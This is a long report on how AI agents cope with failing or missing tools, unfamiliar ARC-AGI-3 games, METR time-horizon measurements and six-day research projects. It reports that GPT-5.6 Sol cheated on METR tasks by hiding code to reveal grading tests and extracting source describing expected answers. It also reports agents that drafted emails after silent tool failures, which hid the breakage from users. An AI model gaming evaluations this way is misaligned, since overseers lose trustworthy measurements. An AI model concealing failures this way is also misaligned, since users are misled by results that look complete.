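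A request counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the supporting tools it needed and took no forbidden action, such as sending an email without permission. The table shows completion after request 40.

| Model | Group B keeps working | Only group C works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

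In one transcript, DeepSeek chose group A at the start and kept using it through both changes. After two failed calls, it wrote that everything had failed, took some meeting times from a time-zone tool and drafted the invitation anyway. In another session, MiMo responded to the change by making more than twice as many calls, all to the two groups it had already used. It then drafted an email reporting that no time was available. In both cases, a user who saw only the final message would have had little reason to suspect a broken tool.

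GPT-5.5 usually avoided this by calling several groups for the same request, so it nearly always included one that worked. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same and completed 99% of requests after the switch to group C, though Ye ran it only six times because of the cost. The sudden change caused few failures for the strongest models but many redundant calls. Making redundant calls may be reasonable when tools are unreliable and calls are cheap.

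Ye also measured how precisely the agents switched. If sₖ is the share of tool-group calls that go to the working group after the kth change, the score for the whole session is the product

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that always calls two groups scores at most 0.5 for each period, even if it completes every request. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, and neither missed the working group after the switch to group C. MiMo and Gemini barely improved.

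It is debatable how much this counts in favour of adaptive reasoning. The two stronger models could evidently carry out the right strategy, and they had to discover for themselves that group C worked. But a person had told them the strategy, and coming up with it was most of what the test was meant to measure. Ye also tried giving the models more information about the failure, by changing the error message to say that a tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek switched no more accurately than before, although Ye tried this in only a few sessions.

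Ye found the same differences between GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo in a second harness, so the pattern is not specific to one. It may still depend on the models working inside a harness. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all but one of the models in a plain card-sorting task found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. A long record of past tool calls may encourage a model to continue as before, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Ye did not test people, so the experiment can't show how they would have coped with the same tools.

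### When the tool is missing

When a tool fails, a working equivalent may exist elsewhere. If none does, the agent has to make one or find another approach. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, tested this with ToolHop-Pro, a set of 995 questions that require an average of about four tools each.

The researchers first separated tools that fetch outside information, such as search engines, from tools that only calculate or manipulate text. A model without a calculator could write its own, but it can't know today's weather without looking it up. They then ran three versions of the test, one with every tool, one without the calculating and text tools, and one in which those tools failed at random.

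Their method, CAR (short for "create and replan"), puts a planner in charge of a separate component that writes new tools in Python. One of their examples asks whether the area of a circle is a prime number after rounding up, where the radius is the fourth-to-last digit of the 100th Fibonacci number. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two.) The process runs as follows:

1. The planner sees that it has no Fibonacci tool and requests one.
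2. The first version of the tool calls itself too many times and crashes.
3. A reviewing component diagnoses the problem, and the planner asks for a more efficient version.
4. The new tool works, and the required digit is 5. The area is about 78.54, which rounds up to 79.
5. The agent writes another tool to test for primes, which confirms that 79 is prime.

CAR allows three quick retries of a failed step before it revises the plan. The revised plan keeps the steps that have succeeded and replaces the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models using plain tool calls, the ReAct method of alternating thoughts and actions, or CAR.

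| Model and method | All tools | Tools missing | Tools failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain calls | 47.7 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 50.2 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o, CAR | 51.3 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-Plus, plain calls | 47.9 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Plus, ReAct | 39.7 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-Plus, CAR | 54.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 |

With plain calls, both models lost more than ten points when tools were missing or unreliable. When a needed tool was missing, GPT-4o often called functions that didn't exist or tried to work out the answer directly. With CAR, neither model lost more than two points.

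Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to make new tools matters more than raw reasoning power, because Qwen3-Plus with CAR beat GPT-4o with ReAct when tools were missing. The GPT-4o results support a weaker claim, since CAR's advantage over ReAct was about four points with missing tools and almost nothing with failing ones. The researchers say that ReAct agents tend to get stuck retrying a broken tool, but GPT-4o with ReAct scored the same with failing tools as with working ones.

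The researchers also used old models and ran them without extended reasoning. Many current agents have a code interpreter from the start, so they can write a missing function without a special method. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game. ToolHop-Pro shows most clearly that a better harness can remove much of this failure without changing the model's weights. It doesn't test the harder case, in which the missing tool supplied information that the agent can't calculate.

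### When a tool may be wrong

The broken tools described so far reported that they had failed, but a tool can also return a wrong answer that looks like any other answer. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied whether agents notice when to distrust a tool.

Their agents sorted research papers into 40 subject areas. The tool was a graph neural network, which makes predictions from the links between items, in this case citations between papers. When called, it returned a predicted subject and a confidence level. A separate call returned a warning score, which the instructions described as higher when the prediction was more likely to be wrong.

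The main agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights. Its answers matched the tool's predictions 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases it made only one call, reading the prediction but not the warning score. Larger models in the same family deferred to the tool more, with average agreement rising from 60% for the model with 1.5 billion weights to about 97% for the one with 3 billion.

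To estimate how much accuracy the agent with the prediction tool lost, Wang and Vemuri compared it with an ideal selector that always picked the right agent to trust from three: that agent, one with no tool, and one that could look up the subjects of linked papers. On papers linked mostly to others on the same subject, the agent with the prediction tool was right 71% of the time, the agent that looked up linked papers 81%, and the ideal selector 93%.

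The researchers argue that the first agent ignored better alternatives. This criticism is partly unfair, since the agent had no way to look up the subjects of linked papers. Its real alternative was its own judgement, which did much worse. Without tools, the same model was right on only 42% of these papers. The ideal selector also had access to the correct answers. The researchers then tried realistic rules for choosing between the agents. One simple rule switched to the agent that looked up linked papers whenever enough of those papers shared a subject. It raised accuracy on this group from 71% to 83% but lowered it on the other papers, so there was no overall gain. Across all papers, the researchers estimated that rules based on clues such as the tool's confidence could recover at most about a third of the ideal selector's advantage. An agent in this position should mostly defer to its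 tool, but the first agent's clearest mistake was failing to check a warning it could have retrieved with a single call.

Two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time, and their disagreements with it made them less accurate than the tool alone. The near-total deference therefore seems partly specific to the Qwen family, though the agents were also instructed to consult tools before answering. The experiment included no model above 7 billion parameters, so it gives little reason to expect the same deference from a frontier model.

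### Acting, asking or leaving things alone

An agent has to decide at each step whether it knows enough to proceed. For example, it could book an appointment now, check the calendar again or ask the user. Ordinary records of agents at work are poorly suited to studying this choice because they show only the result of the action taken, not what the alternatives would have led to.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, filled in the missing results by experiment. They worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for conversations that involve tools, and saved its state at 1,036 decision points. From each saved state they tried every available type of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that the agent could undo, or making one that it couldn't. The agent then continued normally to the end. This produced 3,115 outcomes, which they scored by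 the formula

value = success − λ × cost − η × critical error

Success measures whether the agent completed the task, and cost depends on the number and type of interactions. A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required permission. The weights λ and η determine how much cost and critical errors matter.

The researchers trained a small controller, SURE-Act, to predict these values and choose the agent's next type of action. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights. With the 8-billion-weight model, when the controller could intervene throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added a rule that returned control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller had chosen the same type of action three times in a row. Interventions fell to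 23% of decision points, and the score rose to 0.03 above that of the unaided agent.

On unfamiliar types of task, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 across three model sizes, and for two of those sizes the uncertainty range included zero. A fixed schedule that intervened about as often may have done just as well, so it is unclear how much the controller had learned about choosing actions. Critical errors became more frequent with the controller in every test with a reported figure.

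Part of the difficulty is that the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the experiment three times from the same saved states. For these small models, the outcome of a choice depends so much on chance that a single trial is weak evidence about whether acting, searching or asking was right.

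## Can agents master an unfamiliar environment without instructions?

The best agents can now master small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games without explaining their rules or goals. In the more favourable set-up, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than a typical person who had completed the level. In March, the best model had scored 0.5% on the same set of games.

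Part of this improvement comes from better models, and the rest from changes to the software around them. OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about how much the gains from software should count.

### Why puzzles gave way to games

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the third test in ARC Prize's series. People take about 30 seconds to solve each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid test from 2019, but AI systems did badly on it for years. *ARC-AGI-3*, the new test's launch paper, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the test puzzle. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then showed that a language model could make progress by reasoning at length.

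ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. People need about five minutes to solve one. That year's winning competition entry used a small model trained on artificial puzzles and scored 24%. Commercial reasoning models also improved quickly.

ARC Prize came to suspect that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few test items would be new to the model. ARC Prize saw a hint of this when testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, as ARC's own files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model had evidently seen ARC data in training, but this one example doesn't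 show how much that raised its score.

Games are harder to prepare for in this way if each has its own rules. They also test whether a player can find the evidence it needs, which the grid puzzles didn't test because they included all the evidence at the start.

### A game with no instructions

Each game takes place on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The board changes only in response to the player's actions, so there is no time pressure. A model receives the board as text, along with a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

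One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player who knows nothing about it might press a key and notice that one small block moves. More presses show that some cells stop the block and that touching certain other blocks ends the attempt. The player still has to guess what counts as winning, find a route and change it when a patrol gets in the way. These steps correspond to the four abilities that ARC Prize set out to test:

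- **exploration**, or acting in order to get information
- **modelling**, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next
- **goal-setting**, or working out what to aim for
- **planning and execution**, or finding a sequence of actions and correcting it along the way

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on ideas that people acquire early in life, including solid objects, simple geometry, gravity and that some things pursue goals.

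The designers also checked that the games differed. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. To rule out luck, they aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 attempts. Opening levels can be easier, and random play beats the first level of one game about once in 355 attempts.

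The 135 games are in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses the 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. Testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company's servers, so they could leak even though the company has to agree not to keep the data. The term "hidden games" below refers to the semi-private set.

Scores on the public and hidden games are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In its launch paper, it described the public games as materially easier, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder and expects systems to do better on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the few models with a reported score on both, did better on the public games.

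### What people can do

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco and paid each $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two finished.

This is the basis for ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim means that every game is solvable by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

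### How the score works

An agent scores higher if it needs fewer actions. Thinking, taking notes and running calculations don't count as actions, since they don't affect the game. Restarting a level does count, as *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains.

For each level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the agent took. Then

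level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

At launch, the formula's baseline was the second-best player on each level, and, according to The Decoder, an agent got no extra credit for beating it. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level and introduced the allowance of 1.15. One reason was that in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a single lucky player could set an unfair standard. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

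The revised paper gives two different maximums for a level score. The maximum is 115% in the text, but the formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a score of up to 132%. The difference affects only levels where the agent beats the baseline.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Suppose an agent plays a six-level game as follows:

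| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0% |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0% |

The weights add up to 21, so the score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 = 4.75 / 21 ≈ 22.6%

A game's score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, which here is 10/21, or 47.6%, so very fast play on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

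This agent completed two-thirds of the levels but scored less than a quarter of the points. The scoring is even harsher on agents that complete fewer levels. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5%. The scores from early 2026 are therefore consistent with models that could often complete the tutorial levels but got little further.

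The LessWrong commenter momom2 argues that the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI came largely from the scoring. The baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, while the formula lowers an agent's score for any inefficiency. This criticism of the headline comparison is fair, since OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. But momom2 also calls the score close to a binary test of whether an agent matches the best human. That is an overstatement now that the baseline is the median successful player. An agent that takes one and a half times as many actions as that player still scores 44% for the level, and models since March have scored at many points along the scale.

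### The rise in scores

These are verified results on the hidden games, all with ARC Prize's plain harness, which gives the model no tools.

| Model | Month (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

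Changes to the harness could in principle explain some of the increase. In the spring, according to the prompt, the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. In July, OpenAI described a harness that kept past moves and brief notes but dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. In September, ARC Prize described its "Standard harness" as letting a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep throughout a game. These descriptions could all refer to the same setup, or the harness may have become somewhat better at preserving notes. Since ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, the scores in the trend are probably close to comparable. A small change in note-keeping would also be unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

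Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between scores mean little. The runs are also expensive. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, or $475 a game, although ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 a run. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition covers much cheaper systems. Entrants must publish their code and run their systems under strict limits on computing power. "The Duck" by Tufa Labs won first place at the first milestone, which closed at the end of June. It is a small open-source language model that treats each game as an interactive programming problem and plays by writing and running Python code.

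### How Astra plays

In the Standard harness, Astra chose which notes to keep and invented a compact notation for them. In a game with rotating and extending parts, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, identified by the numbers of their colours, 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which point on the board controlled which part, or where the player was, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

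Such notes are a simple world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise. Precision is useful when a harness discards the reasoning behind each move, because a model with vague notes would have to work out the rules again.

Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline when run in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. The results contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because a model might eventually solve a game but need far more trial and error. ARC Prize now describes a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has understood the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently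 as a person.

The comparison covers only experience inside the game. Astra could reason at length before each move and kept a more exact record than human memory allows, while the human testers had no scratch pad. A person with unlimited time and a way to write everything down might also have needed fewer moves. Still, the result is strong evidence that language model agents can succeed in new environments without trying many more options than people do.

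When ARC Prize let it run code in the maze game, Astra wrote programs for route-finding and combat, one to model the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. Astra built this check itself, whereas agents in long office tasks often submitted work without checking it. Checking is easy in a game, however, because the correct next board appears after every move.

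### What a harness can add

While developing the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. In one extreme case, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the public game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35, another public game.

A single board contains 4,096 cells, so a full record of past boards soon fills the context window. Duke's harness lets the model write Python code to search the record and extract the relevant parts.

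ARC Prize concludes from the contrast that a specially engineered harness works on games its designers have seen and fails on others. The evidence for this is not entirely clear, because tr87 is not among the three games that the launch paper names as the researchers' targets. If the Duke team had not seen it, their harness transferred to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The harness may also have failed on bp35 because the game is difficult. It was among the hardest for people, while half of those who tried tr87 finished it. The experiment does clearly show that Opus 4.6 could understand the text version of a board and was much more capable than its score of 0% suggested.

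Other high scores on the public games are weak evidence of adaptation. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% by replaying recorded human solutions, to show how easy it is to cheat on public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human knowledge built in as possible and scores 95.3%.

Agents can supply such knowledge too. In August, Bedi (2026) announced in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 had completed all 183 public levels with a perfect score. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is an impressive way to pass on knowledge, but an agent that starts with a manual is no longer working out a new game for itself. Bedi's company makes agent software, so it has an interest in the result.

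General-purpose tools don't guarantee a high score either. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent program, to play the public games with memory and code execution. It scored 5.2%.

### The two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the official harness for making the model forget in two ways.

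First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board took up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than about 40 boards. Some levels take people about 50 actions, so the start of a level could be deleted before the model reached the end.

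Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning in the conversation and using compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% score comes from the hidden games, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the gain.

ARC Prize's tests of Astra are stronger evidence because ARC Prize runs the benchmark and compared the two kinds of harness on the hidden games. The rows show the reasoning effort ARC Prize requested.

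| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, hidden games | Provider Adapter, hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the Standard harness was remembering what it had worked out, rather than working it out. More thinking on each turn can partly make up for lost memory, since the model can reconstruct the rules from its notes.

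The first row is harder to explain because the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with effort set to "none". If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter has no reasoning to preserve, and the gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

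### Help for the task or help for the model

Chollet designed the benchmark, and the case against special harnesses follows from his definition of intelligence. If engineers study the games and build a harness around them, the score partly measures the engineers' intelligence. The launch paper distinguishes two forms of the problem. A harness or model may be fitted to particular public games or to this type of game in general, for example through training on thousands of imitations or built-in strategies. ARC Prize adds that people solve games at its testing centre without a briefing, and it expects a future AGI to do the same.

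OpenAI's settings contain no information about any game, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex for ordinary work, so they fit neither description. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, because human testers could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning is at an unusual disadvantage when the harness removes that reasoning.

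ARC Prize replies that a plain harness treats every company's model the same way. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. By this argument, a model that can't keep adequate notes has a real weakness, which the harness only exposes. Astra's score of 62.7% shows that a model can do quite well with notes alone.

The two positions were closer than they first appeared. The launch paper allowed for whatever a company runs behind its model's interface, and it predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up there, as chain-of-thought reasoning had. OpenAI was asking ARC Prize to turn on features that already existed behind the interface. In September, ARC Prize agreed to report results from both harnesses with separate labels. Chollet and others reviewed the announcement before publication. The objection to harnesses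 made for this type of game still stands.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) helps explain why it is reasonable to report both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores. It treats rewording the task description or removing images as a change to the environment, and compares agents only in the same environment. OpenAI's settings change what the agent keeps of its own past but not the information it gets from the game, so they produce a different agent facing the same test. The Provider Adapter score is the better measure of whether such an agent can master an unfamiliar game, while the Standard score is the better basis for comparing models.

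Other cases are harder to classify. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes four versions of a Codex agent. In each, an outside program sends prompts and restarts levels, while Codex does all the reasoning about the game. One version also starts with ready-made programs for verifying a model of the game. These programs don't reveal the rules of any game, but they give the agent a strategy that a person thought would suit such games.

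Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that revises itself during play, including after each lost attempt and each new level. Every remembered rule has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), so that a mistaken early guess is less likely to mislead the agent later. Such ratings would be useful in many kinds of work. But if someone added them after watching models fail at ARC-AGI-3, the harness would also contain a lesson that the models had not learned for themselves. Running such a harness unchanged on an unrelated task would test how general it is.

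### What success on these games shows

Astra's results are strong evidence that a language model agent can work out a new environment without being given a description of it. This counters part of some critics' claim that agents need either a description of the environment or training on it. Nobody told Astra the rules or goals, and its weights stayed fixed while it played. By default, ARC Prize's harnesses also provide no code interpreter or web search, so the 99.9% score required little beyond the model and a way of preserving its context. This setup is close to the bare model, one of the three systems that people confuse in this debate.

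Practice on similar games is a more serious worry. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for about five months when Astra came out, and OpenAI had studied it closely enough to publish an analysis. A developer could have trained a model on many invented games of the same type, as ARC Prize suspected had happened with the grid puzzles. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. The designers also deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so imitations of the public games would be imperfect preparation. But Chollet's definition requires an account of how much practice a system has had, which nobody outside the company can give for a commercial model.

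A result from another game provides some reassurance. OpenAI cites a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. However, this was a single demonstration, and people have written extensively about the game's predecessor. A more convincing test would use new games from designers who had no contact with ARC Prize or the model's developer.

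The design of the games also limits what can be concluded from them. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can settle a question. The player sees the whole board after every move, although some games keep part of their state hidden. The game doesn't advance while the agent thinks, a mistake at worst forces a restart, and reaching the next level confirms that the agent has found the right goal.

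Office work has few of these features. A new email can change an expense claim halfway through, a deleted file may be gone for good, and nothing confirms that the finished claim is correct. Astra's partial score on the long computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 was 72.6%, well below its near-perfect result on the games, even though the computer tasks came with instructions and used familiar kinds of software. The two scales measure different things, but the contrast suggests that discovering hidden rules is no longer the hardest part of such work for this model.

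ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI system can improve itself. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would have no hidden win condition to discover, so the agent would have to decide what is worth achieving.

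## Can agents carry a long, open-ended project through?

Agents can complete a very long project when software can check the work along the way. In May 2026, agents supervised by one engineer translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days. Agents have done much worse at research, which has no such check. They spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had set the questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

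### How METR measures length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the agent runs.

METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4.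 METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

These people start each task with no background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write it is

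p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For the chance to be 80%, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours, and if b is 0.5, it is 45 minutes. The gap is wide when task length is a poor predictor of whether the agent succeeds. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks short enough that few of them are ones it always fails.

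A user who wants near-certainty has to give the agent much shorter tasks. With b at 1, the same agent's 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

### The 2026 values

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that agents complete with 50% success, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

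| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | – |

In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The set contains few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those are more often guesses. The best models also pass nearly every task. Estimating a time horizon, the task length at which success drops to one half, requires a good number of failures. Without them, a wide range of horizons fits the data almost equally well.

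GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

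| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

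In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

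This contrast matters because most of the earlier tasks were unusually tidy, with a self-contained problem, a clear goal and an automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic test. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on tidy tasks could therefore have a much shorter one on ordinary work.

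### Six days on a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no answer key. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

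One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives have shifted away from what it was prepared for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the general-purpose harness that ARC Prize also tried on its games.

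The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw itself, which the researchers fixed. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data-shift paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The authors objected to badly chosen data, unsupported conclusions and writing they could hardly follow.

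The logs show that both agents began with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data-shift agent considered six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few attempts doesn't show that every attempt must fail.

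The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

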